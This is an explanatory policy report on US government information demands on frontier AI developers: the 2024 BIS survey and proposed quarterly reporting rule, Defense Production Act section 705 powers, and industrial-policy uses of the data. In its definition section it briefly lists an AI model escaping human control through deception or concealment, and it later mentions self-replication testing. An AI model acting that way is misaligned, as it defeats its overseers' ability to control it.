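# What governments need to know about developers of dual-use foundation models, and how they use it in industrial policy

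## What governments want to know about AI developers, and why

Some governments collect information on how many organisations build the most capable general-purpose AI models, what those organisations plan to train, what computing hardware they hold and what their models can do. Much of this information is collected for public safety. US officials have also tied it to economic policy, arguing that a government must understand the industry before it can decide whether to encourage the development of such models or help pay for particular kinds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys industries on which defence depends, set out that view in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It proposed that developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, should report to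 it every quarter.

BIS first considered defence suppliers, which already used AI in their products. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used it to improve manoeuvrability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar to separate signals from noise, and sellers of cybersecurity software to detect attacks faster. BIS reasoned that dual-use foundation models could improve all these products further, and that American suppliers would have to adopt them to stay competitive because industries and governments abroad were already working to build them into their own defences. The government therefore had to be ready to ensure that American suppliers could obtain models from American companies. To do that, it needed to know how many US companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to develop them or had the necessary hardware, and what the models under development were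 like. Officials could then determine "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of the models in general or to support specific types.

Two steps in this argument rested more on expectation than on evidence. The products that BIS cited, such as an aircraft that Shield AI had flown with an AI pilot, illustrate the use of AI in general. BIS noted that its reporting threshold exceeded all or virtually all models then in use, so hardly any supplier could have been relying on a model that large. BIS also cited no sign of a shortage. It described every company likely to fall under the rule as a well-resourced technology company, and an industry made up of such companies does not usually need public help.

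The expected demand did materialise. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, reports that four American AI companies signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the Defense Department in July 2025, and that by May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Supply turned out to depend on developers' terms of use, which BIS had not discussed. Anthropic, one of the four contractors of 2025, was absent from the 2026 group after it refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A count of developers would have included Anthropic without showing that defence suppliers might lose access to its models over those terms.

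The policy behind the proposal lasted a little under fifteen months:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, which obliged the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of dual-use foundation models and from owners of large computing clusters.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models.
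- 11 September 2024: BIS published its proposed rule, which would have turned the single survey into quarterly reporting.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Under a further order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), officials had to review everything that agencies had done under the old one.

### The basic terms

The order and the proposed rule share one definition. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets five conditions together:

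1. Its developer trained it on broad data.
2. It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling each item.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output.
4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

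The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control or oversight by deception or concealment. A model counts even if its developer releases it with safeguards against these uses. The size condition was particular to the order. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that AI researchers commonly use the term "foundation model" without requiring a minimum number of parameters, and that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities.

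The fifth condition concerns what a finished model can do, which a company cannot know for certain before training. Officials therefore based the reporting requirement on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which companies can calculate in advance. Under the proposed rule, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for ten million seconds, or nearly four months, reaches 10^22. The reporting threshold was 10^26, ten thousand times as much. The threshold is an imperfect substitute for the definition, because a model below it might be good at finding software flaws and a model above it might have no particular dangerous ability. Under the BIS proposal, any training run above 10^26 operations would have triggered the duty to report.

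A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by a network fast enough for them to keep exchanging partial results as they train one model together. If machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C have no direct link. BIS proposed to cover clusters with connections above 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum throughout.

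The industrial base consists of the companies, workers, plants and technology on which a country's defence and essential supply depend. A missile's industrial base includes its parts suppliers as well as the company that assembles it, and one slow supplier can delay the whole weapon. When President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for munitions in June 2026, he cited fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks in his memorandum, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. BIS uses industrial base surveys to find such weak points. In November 2026, as Newsroom America relayed, it and the Department of War (the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department) announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what holds back 3D printing for defence.

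Industrial policy is government action meant to change which goods or technologies a country's industry produces. Two months before that survey, the same department had put $11.4 million into Stellant Systems, a California company, to expand its production of satellite amplifiers. Without the money, Stellant would presumably have made fewer, or made them later. Critics object to how broad such action has become. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties use the 1950 Act to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

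### Four kinds of information

BIS asked for numbers, plans, and information about hardware and capabilities all together, without linking each to a decision. These kinds of information can settle quite different questions.

The number of developers affects whether the government should stimulate development at all. If a single American company builds these models, defence suppliers depend on its prices, reliability and willingness to sell. If a dozen do, the case for public encouragement is weaker. In the Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, a range wide enough to support either conclusion. BIS counted non-profit bodies as companies and said that the term might also cover universities and research centres. The rule excluded foreign developers without an American presence, so officials could not have used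 the count alone to tell whether the United States was ahead or behind.

Governments want to know developers' plans so that they can time their own actions and judge whether public money would add anything. A subsidy for a model that a company will train anyway changes little. BIS proposed that companies report the training runs and cluster purchases they expected within six months. That is enough warning to arrange a test of a new model, but short notice for designing, funding and awarding a programme of support.

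Information about hardware helps governments tell whether they have a shortage of machines or a shortage of organisations able or willing to train models. The 2023 order required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. If several research groups want to train large models but no suitable cluster is open to them, they need access to computing power, and grants for model design would not solve the problem. The government was already providing such access on a small scale through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and students computing power, data and models from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners.

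Data on capabilities help officials choose which types of model to support. BIS pointed to defence work in which the margin for error is small and an unreliable product could injure or kill someone. If tests showed that all current models were too unreliable for such work, officials could support research on reliability, since more of the same models would be of little use. The same reasoning applies if current models are too vulnerable to cyberattack. Capability data are the hardest of the four kinds to interpret, because a company's own test results depend on what it chose to test and how much effort it put into the tests.

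### Safety oversight and industrial support

Governments can use the same facts about AI developers for both safety oversight and industrial support. Safety officials use them to find dangers and judge whether a developer has guarded against them, while industrial policy officials use them to decide what the country should produce more of. If a developer reports that its new model finds software flaws unusually well, for example, a safety official would want to know whether someone could steal the model and whether its safeguards hold. An industrial policy official would see a useful product for cybersecurity suppliers and ask whether enough American companies offer one.

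The purposes can also conflict. Having more developers makes supply more secure but adds places from which a dangerous model might escape. When questioned, a company may play up its models' capabilities if it hopes for a grant, or play them down if it fears restrictions.

Biden's order required reporting to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" under the Defense Production Act, a phrase that combined supply with safety oversight. BIS separated the two in its 2024 notice. After the passage on stimulating development, it gave a reason for wanting to know about each of reliability, cybersecurity and misuse. It needed to know how developers had trained and tested their models so that it could judge which ones defence suppliers could use. It needed to know about security measures because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate a model. And it wanted the results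 of red-team testing (structured attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities) on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication, because foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models against the United States.

BIS tied even misuse testing to industry, writing that the results would help the government determine whether "investments in the defense industrial base are needed" to secure access to safe AI and counter dangerous capabilities. This wording suits section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law on which BIS relied, which compels companies to give information and expressly allows studies of what the industrial base can do for national defence. Whether a safety test belongs in such a study is open to dispute. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, objected that the order's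 disclosure duties lacked a connection to the Act's traditional goals, such as boosting production and stockpiling. BIS came closest to supplying that connection in its passage on stimulating development.

In public, officials spoke mostly of safety. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), issued three days after the survey went out, listed the compulsory reports under risks to safety and security and singled out "AI safety test results". According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told an audience at Stanford University that companies would have to share "the safety data" each time they trained a new large language model. The industrial purpose was clearer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Commerce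 Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), in which Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the reports as a continuation of the bureau's long history of defence industrial base surveys.

The planned questions had the same emphasis as the speeches. BIS says that most of its industrial base surveys cover employment, supply chains, financial performance, production, research spending, investment and competitive outlook, which are the things an official weighing a subsidy would want to know. The topics BIS listed for AI developers were their training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the trained parameters), red-team results, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. BIS left itself room to ask more, and might later have added questions about money and markets. But the questions as drafted would have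 given officials a good deal of information about whether a model was dangerous or secure, and little about whether its developer needed government help.

Since the revocation, American officials have pursued the two purposes separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 order under which developers may voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government examination before release, mainly to assess their capabilities in cyberattack and defence. A presidential memorandum three days later addressed supply by ordering that the most advanced models be made broadly available to national security staff. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures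 about AI systems that help build their successors.

The call to support a specific type of model came from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In a joint report on Chinese AI in November 2026, the committee found that the United States had no competitive alternative to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at the price and performance customers wanted. It recommended that the country build one. The finding depends on price and on what American businesses had chosen to use, and BIS had listed neither among its topics in 2024.

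## The legal power to demand answers from companies

BIS could have asked AI developers about prices and customers in 2024. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which sets few limits on what the government may ask about but does limit the purposes for which it may ask. Critics of the AI reporting rule argued that President Biden had gone beyond those purposes.

### What section 705 allows

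Congress gave the President the power to demand answers from "any person". The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey regulation, *15 CFR Part 702*, defines the term to cover individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and any other organised group, along with state, local and federal agencies. The definition includes non-profits, as the AI proposal did, and a company can receive a demand without holding a defence contract.

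According to the wording quoted in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief (Mehra, 2025), the President may obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the Act. The President may also obtain information for "industry studies" of what the American industrial base can do to support national defence. Officials usually use the first power when applying another part of the Act. For example, an official deciding whether a defence order should go ahead of civilian orders can demand the facts needed to decide. An industry study can take place before the government has any decision to make.

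The government can demand information by regulation, which binds a whole class of companies, or by subpoena, which orders a named person to answer. It can require companies to write reports and keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. On this wording, officials could inspect a data centre just as they could a missile factory. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) lets a company keep its original records on its own premises if it supplies a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on what the records contain. Anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

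A company that refuses to answer risks both civil and criminal proceedings. If it ignores a BIS subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order an answer, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply also faces criminal penalties of a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for the well-resourced technology companies that BIS expected its AI rule to cover, so the main deterrents are prison and contempt.

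Companies also have few grounds for refusing to answer. Under Part 702, a non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not exempt a company, because the duty under the Act overrides private contracts. Section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying a rule under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential or for which the company has requested confidential treatment. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks.

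The government may release the information only if it determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A finding that publication would help competitors, investors or voters would not be enough. The subsection does not require the government to warn the company first or ask a court. Because of this secrecy, if officials justify a subsidy with survey data, outsiders can see the conclusion and perhaps some totals for the industry, but they cannot check the answers behind them.

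### From the President to the survey office

Presidents delegate these powers. Part 702 lets BIS use the section 705 powers over information that were originally the President's, and BIS cites Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, as part of the regulation's legal basis. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, was also given the power to decide on confidentiality, and so decides whether anyone outside BIS may see the answers it collects.

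Biden's 2023 AI order used this existing authority and added an instruction to question AI developers. President Trump removed that instruction when he revoked the order, but Part 702 remains, and nothing in it would prevent BIS from sending AI developers an ordinary survey.

### How an ordinary survey works

BIS reproduces the regulation for companies that receive its survey on active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. Before sending any survey, BIS must establish the survey's scope and purpose, check that both fall within its powers under the Act, and confirm that it does not already have adequate data from an authoritative source. The last requirement would matter for AI because a developer that had already given the same facts to another agency could ask why BIS needed them again.

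A survey then proceeds as follows:

1. BIS sends a letter to organisations that the government has identified as suppliers or customers in the industry. The letter explains the objectives, how the results will help the government, and how BIS will keep the answers confidential.
2. The recipient fills in an electronic questionnaire by the deadline. Totals do not count as an answer where BIS has asked for specific details.
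3. An authorised official at the company certifies that the answers are complete and correct.
4. BIS returns incomplete answers for correction, and can issue a subpoena to a company that does not comply.

Recipients can ask for more time, but BIS generally grants no more than two weeks at once, and the original deadline applies until BIS agrees to change it. BIS may excuse an organisation that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject, closed more than a year ago, or has been in business for less than a year. It can also excuse one for which answering would be impractical. Excusing new businesses does little harm in a survey of established factories, but it could leave the newest entrants out of a count of AI developers, and those companies would show whether the industry was still attracting competitors.

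The questions vary, but most surveys cover finance, employment, supply chains, locations, customers, operations and equipment. For drug ingredients, the answers could show which factories depend on a single foreign source for a chemical, whether they make enough money to stay open, and how much more they could produce with new equipment. BIS counts a supplier as a sole source only if there is no alternative in the United States or abroad. An official considering public support would want to know about such a supplier, because its closure would stop production elsewhere.

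BIS assures recipients of the drug-ingredient survey that their answers will not affect their organisation's eligibility for government funding, and that it will treat any forecasts as speculative and use them only for combined statistics. The funding assurance reduces the temptation to misreport, because a factory owner has no reason to exaggerate a shortage to win a grant or hide financial trouble to avoid losing one. Officials can still use the combined results to decide that the country needs more of an ingredient, but they have to choose which producer to support on other evidence, such as applications for funding.

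This arrangement works less well in an industry with few companies, and BIS expected its AI rule to cover 15 at most. If only two of them built a particular type of model, a finding that the country lacked capacity in that type would closely describe those two, and any support programme would probably involve them. Forecasts raise a similar problem. A combined forecast is enough to estimate future supplies of a drug ingredient, but BIS wanted each AI developer's own plans for the next six months. The funding assurance is also weaker than the confidentiality rule because Part 702 contains no such assurance, so companies could rely on it only if BIS repeated it for each new survey.

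### Whether the power covers reports on AI

Mehra's brief argues that it does not, starting from the Act's definition of "national defense". The full definition, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), covers military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activities. It also includes certain emergency preparedness activities and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Mehra reasons that when Congress defines a term, the listed meaning is the only one, so a President cannot add the general risks of a new technology.

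Mehra reviews how Presidents have used the law, from defence contracts in the Korean War to vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and concludes that it was meant for real shortages of physical goods. By this standard, Presidents of both parties have overreached, such as when Trump ordered meat-processing plants to stay open and when Biden intervened in the baby formula shortage even though shoppers could buy other brands. Grabow makes a similar complaint about the law as a whole.

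Mehra compares the Act's definition of national defence with the aims of the AI order, which included labelling AI-generated content, reducing discrimination and protecting workers. None of these aims fits that definition. Mehra expected the order to have trouble in court.

The government's case rests on two parts of the law. Section 705 expressly allows industry studies, so the government can ask questions without showing that it is about to order goods or finance a factory. The Act's definition of national defence also covers protecting critical infrastructure, which includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would severely damage national security, including economic security and public health or safety. Mehra accepts that protecting power grids against cyberattack falls within this definition. A model that could find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software is at least relevant to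 that task.

The statute gives little support to the claim that the Act is only a wartime law. Mehra's own history shows that Congress added energy production to the Act's definition of national defence in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 2001. The opening policy statement calls on agencies that buy for national defence to "continuously assess" what the industrial base, including its skilled and technical workers, can supply in both peacetime and emergencies. That wording supports regular reporting by companies, but only indirectly, because it sets a policy for agencies and puts no duty on companies. Mehra's emphasis on physical goods is also open to question. Presidents Carter and Reagan used the law to support research into synthetic fuels, fibre optics and microelectronics, so there are precedents for supporting a technology before it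 is in production.

Mehra makes a stronger argument in asking what each piece of information is for. The number of developers, their plans and the size of their computing clusters all help show what the industrial base can do, and a BIS study of almost any industry would include their equivalents. Information on a model's reliability or security also fits if defence suppliers will build the model into their products. Results from tests of whether a model can help users with biological weapons are harder to justify as part of an industry study, because they concern what an enemy could do with a product. The government could instead argue that it needed those results to administer the Act, since homeland security is part of national defence. It would then have to identify which power under the Act the results would help it use. The main titles let it prioritise certain orders and finance production,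 but neither creates a system for controlling dangerous products.

The broad social aims that Mehra quotes are less damaging than they look, because they were aims of the whole order. Biden justified the reporting duty more narrowly, as a way to keep safe and reliable AI available.

It is also unclear whether the government can require regular reports. Section 705 lets it "require such reports and the keeping of such records", which seems to allow quarterly reporting. But Part 702 defines a survey as a request that supports an assessment and a corresponding study of an industry or technology. Requiring quarterly reports with no end date and no planned study would have been closer to supervision. It might still have been lawful, but BIS could not have defended it just by citing its long record of surveys.

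### Was the industrial-policy reason an afterthought?

The timing gives some grounds for suspicion. BIS set out its detailed argument about stimulating development more than seven months after it sent the first AI survey, which the White House had presented as a safety measure. BIS's planned questions also left out most of the information needed to decide on public support.

But this kind of reason predates the AI rule. Under Part 702, a standard purpose of BIS industry studies is to recommend policies that improve the "international competitiveness" of particular American industries and their ability to meet defence needs. Biden's order had already referred to the availability of AI in 2023. Most likely, the White House wanted safety information, chose a law about industrial capacity to get it, and left BIS to explain the connection. BIS's explanation was genuine for the questions about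 companies, plans and hardware. It looks added afterwards for the dangerous-capability tests, which officials would probably have wanted to know about even if they had no interest in supporting the industry. Trump revoked the order while the rule was still a proposal, which left the legal dispute unresolved.

### Expiry and renewal

Under a sunset clause, most of the Act's powers expire on a date that Congress sets. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. In the past 40 years Congress has let the powers lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse covered the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush had to reproduce some of the Act's provisions by executive order.

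After the 2025 lapse, the next expiry date was 30 September 2026, which the Congressional Research Service still gave in August. Congress postponed it through a temporary spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed the date in section 717(a) of the Defense Production Act to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the spending law by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), or on 3 September according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), which also lists defence production among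 the authorities the law extended.

The extension let the government keep using the Act after September. On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the Act was going to energy projects, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Four days later, the law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) described a presidential finding that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defence. BIS announced its survey on 3D printing in November.

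Congress therefore has to act again by 11 December. In Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight expected full-year spending laws, another temporary law running into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two. Any of these could include a further extension. If the Act lapsed, prosecutions and lawsuits over earlier offences could continue. BIS can complete a single survey between renewals, but a lapse would make a system of quarterly reports harder to run, because it needs an authority that companies expect to last.

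### What the modernisation bill would change

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA for longer, until 30 September 2031, and rewrite its power to demand information. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The following comparison draws on the current law and the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

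| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Information for administering the Act | "Necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion | Necessary |
| Information for industry studies | Whatever the government obtains "in order" to perform them | Information "essential" to performing them |
| Maximum fine for refusing to answer | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for disclosing confidential answers | $10,000 | $100,000 |
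| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban | The government may not use section 705 to obtain it |
| Court for challenges to government action | Federal district courts | Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit |

The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill covers the fines and the ban on sensitive personal information but leaves out the changes to the wording on purposes. Those changes would matter most for AI reporting. At present the government can defend a question as appropriate and point to the President's discretion. Under the bill, a developer could argue that a quarterly forecast or a particular safety test was useful to officials but not necessary. BIS would still have some leeway, because how it defined a study would affect which information was essential to it. The ban on sensitive personal information would have made little difference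 to the 2024 proposal, which concerned models and machines. Because all challenges would go to one court, companies and officials would probably get a single answer on the reach of the law sooner.

The bill would widen the definition of national defence, mainly to cover public health emergencies, but would not add AI to it. It would also create an emerging technology subcommittee within the interagency Defense Production Act Committee to study how AI and other technologies affect activities essential to national defence and how industry could use them. The Congressional Research Service mentions no power for the subcommittee to compel answers from companies.

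The bill would also require each agency that uses the Act's powers over orders and finance to write an annual strategy setting out its most urgent industrial needs, with a timeline and a spending plan. An agency that wanted to support AI models would therefore have to state what it needed and what it planned to spend.

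## The 2024 United States survey and proposed reporting rule

BIS has used section 705 to question AI developers at least once, in a January 2024 survey. Under the rule it proposed that September, any company that trained a large enough model, or planned to, would have had an ongoing duty to contact BIS without waiting for a questionnaire.

### The January survey

BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models, but did not explain in its later notice how it identified them. A company that owned a large computing cluster but trained no models would not have fit that description, even though President Biden's order also covered cluster owners.

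The Bureau of Industry and Security later called this a "pilot survey". The White House had announced in January that the Commerce Department was already making companies report. The law firm Mayer Brown concluded only in September, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), that the White House had probably meant this survey.

BIS did not publish the AI survey's questions, its recipients, the number of answers or any summary of results with the proposed rule. It pointed readers to a government database of earlier industrial base surveys but did not say whether the AI survey was in it.

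The best public evidence of the questions comes from a complaint about them. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, asked BIS to let companies explain some of their survey answers in their own words. Its examples suggest that BIS had asked about:

- whether a company would pause the development or release of a model. SIIA thought it more useful to ask whether the company had the right safeguards in place.
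- what part outside evaluators played in a company's decisions. SIIA replied that they supply valuable evidence but do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release.
- how models scored on a set of benchmarks for general performance.
- what tests for dangerous capabilities had found.
- what safeguards a model had. SIIA wanted companies to be able to count protections built into the applications that use a model.

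SIIA did not quote the questionnaire, so its exact wording remains unknown, but all of these subjects concern performance or safety. If BIS also asked about finances, prices or customers, SIIA did not object to those questions.

The survey answers had little visible effect on what BIS said in public. Almost eight months after the survey, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. It also stated that virtually no model in use was large enough, citing a public tally by the research organisation Epoch AI. Confidentiality may explain this, since BIS could not publish individual answers. But readers of the proposal could not tell whether the survey had found any shortage of developers or models.

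### How the reporting cycle would have worked

The proposed duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It covered those who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired, built or came into possession of a computing cluster above the hardware threshold. It also covered those who planned to do any of these things within six months. BIS intended to cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, in a separate survey with a training threshold a thousand times lower.

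According to the Federal Register notice, the cycle had these steps:

1. **Notice.** The company emails BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January, and identifies the activities it plans for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April covers plans up to 15 October.
2. **Questions.** BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send them.
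3. **Correction.** If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 days to send a revised version. BIS can repeat this until the answers are complete.
4. **Clarification.** If BIS needs an answer explained, the company has seven days to reply, though it can ask for longer.
5. **Nothing to report.** A company that has given notice once but has no further activity must say so by email in each of the next seven quarters. After that it can stay silent until it has something to report.

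Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have had to report only changes. A company's statements that it had nothing to report would have been useful for industrial policy because, for 21 months, they would have shown officials which developers had stopped training at the largest scale. They would not have shown whether a company had run out of money, failed to get hardware or found a cheaper method.

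BIS had to ask companies about at least four topics: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The questions about training and weights covered physical security and cybersecurity, and those about red-team results covered what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Researchers who supported the rule found gaps in this list. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, pointed out that BIS had named particular dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons, in its explanation of the rule but left them out of the regulation itself. METR also objected to the phrase "improve performance on these red-team tests", because better performance on a test of how well a model helps someone build a biological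 weapon would mean the model is more dangerous.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of highly capable AI, pointed out that none of the four topics expressly covered computing clusters, and suggested adding a fifth on the clusters' location, capabilities, use and security (MIRI 2024). BIS could have asked about clusters anyway, since the list was open-ended. But a company that only rents out computing power would have had little to report on the listed topics and no clear idea what BIS wanted from it.

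### A training run between two notices

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a company had no large training run planned on 15 April. Six days later it decides to train a model above the threshold. Training takes five weeks. The dates when BIS writes to the company are assumptions, because the rule did not set them.

| Date in 2025 | What happens | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
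| 15 April | The company has no qualifying plans | Nothing about the run |
| 21 April | The company decides to train the model | Nothing |
| 5 May | Training starts | Nothing |
| 9 June | Training ends | Nothing |
| 15 July | The company sends its quarterly notice | That the run took place |
| 22 July | BIS sends its questions | Nothing more yet |
| 21 August | The company's answers are due | Security measures, control of the weights and test results |
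| 28 August | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete | Nothing more yet |
| 11 September | Revised answers are due | The missing details |

The government would have learned of the run 36 days after it ended, and received the first details after 73 days. The company could have released the model in the meantime, because the rule did not make release depend on reporting.

Whether the July notice had to include a run completed in June depends on how one reads the proposal. BIS wrote in its explanation that quarterly reports would cover activities during the quarter as well as plans for the next six months, but the regulation itself would have required companies to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification". A company that "engages in" a large run would have had to send a notice, but it could have argued that a completed run was no longer a plan and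 did not belong in it. BIS could have resolved this ambiguity with a few words in a final rule.

BIS might have had an earlier warning from reports about hardware. To perform 10^26 operations in five weeks, the company would need to average about 3.3 × 10^19 operations a second, a third of the theoretical capacity at which a cluster became reportable. Since clusters never sustain their theoretical maximum for long, the company would probably need one close to the reportable size or larger. If it owned a reportable cluster, BIS would already have known about it. If it rented one, BIS might have heard about the cluster from the owner without learning what the customer intended to do with it.

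MIRI warned that quarterly dates could encourage a company to start a risky run just after reporting, and proposed that companies tell BIS about unexpected runs promptly, for example within one business week. With that deadline, the government in the example would have heard by 28 April, a week before training began. If BIS had then sent its questions on 5 May, the answers would have been due on 4 June, five days before the run ended. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also asked BIS to request reports outside the quarterly schedule. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, wanted companies to disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them.

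The rule would have worked much better for a run that a company had planned well ahead. With notices every three months, each covering the next six months, such a run would first have appeared in a notice three to six months before it started. Hearing about a developer in July instead of April, as in the example, makes almost no difference to an industrial policy official deciding whether the country needs more developers. But a safety official might hear about a dangerous model after the public had started using it.

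### Fifteen companies and 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that the survey required by the rule would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. SIIA, the Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, another technology trade group, all divided this by 15 companies and arrived at 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took that as the most that BIS expected any company to spend. But 15 was the largest number of companies in BIS's range, so 333 hours is the smallest average consistent with the total. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. The total depends on how many companies respond, so BIS must have assumed a particular number between zero and 15, but it did not say which.

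The estimate of 333 hours a year comes to about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks' work for one person. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the work would involve the people who run the computing hardware, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing power, as well as the lawyers who advise them. Split evenly among these five teams, 83 hours is less than 17 each. That seems low for a company that has to document its security, describe its tests and answer follow-up questions. CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work.

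None of the three gave its own estimate, although any member that had answered the January survey would have known how long it took. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would have needed fewer than two full-time employees. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) defended BIS, calling the costs minimal compared with those of developing large models or running the clusters. That comparison is fair for money, but it does not fully answer the Chamber's point about technical experts, because the people who test models for danger would also have to write up the results.

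SIIA was also worried about start-ups. BIS had already addressed this in its notice, where it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small organisations because they do not usually have access to so much computing power. BIS expected the number of companies covered to grow over the next few years, and said that updating the thresholds could limit the increase.

Open-source projects posed a different problem. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the collection of data on American AI capabilities but objected that nobody may clearly own or possess a model that many contributors built informally. BIS's definition of a company included any organised group, but this did not resolve the problem. Still, someone has to pay for and control a computer large enough to perform 10^26 operations, so BIS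 could usually have found an organisation to ask. It is harder to establish who possesses the weights after release, because anyone may have a copy. BIS had proposed no adjustment to the requirements for open-source models, and the Center asked for one.

### How often to report

The Chamber wanted companies to report once a year. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months, and CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. CCIA added that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, because its staff would have to review a lot of information quickly.

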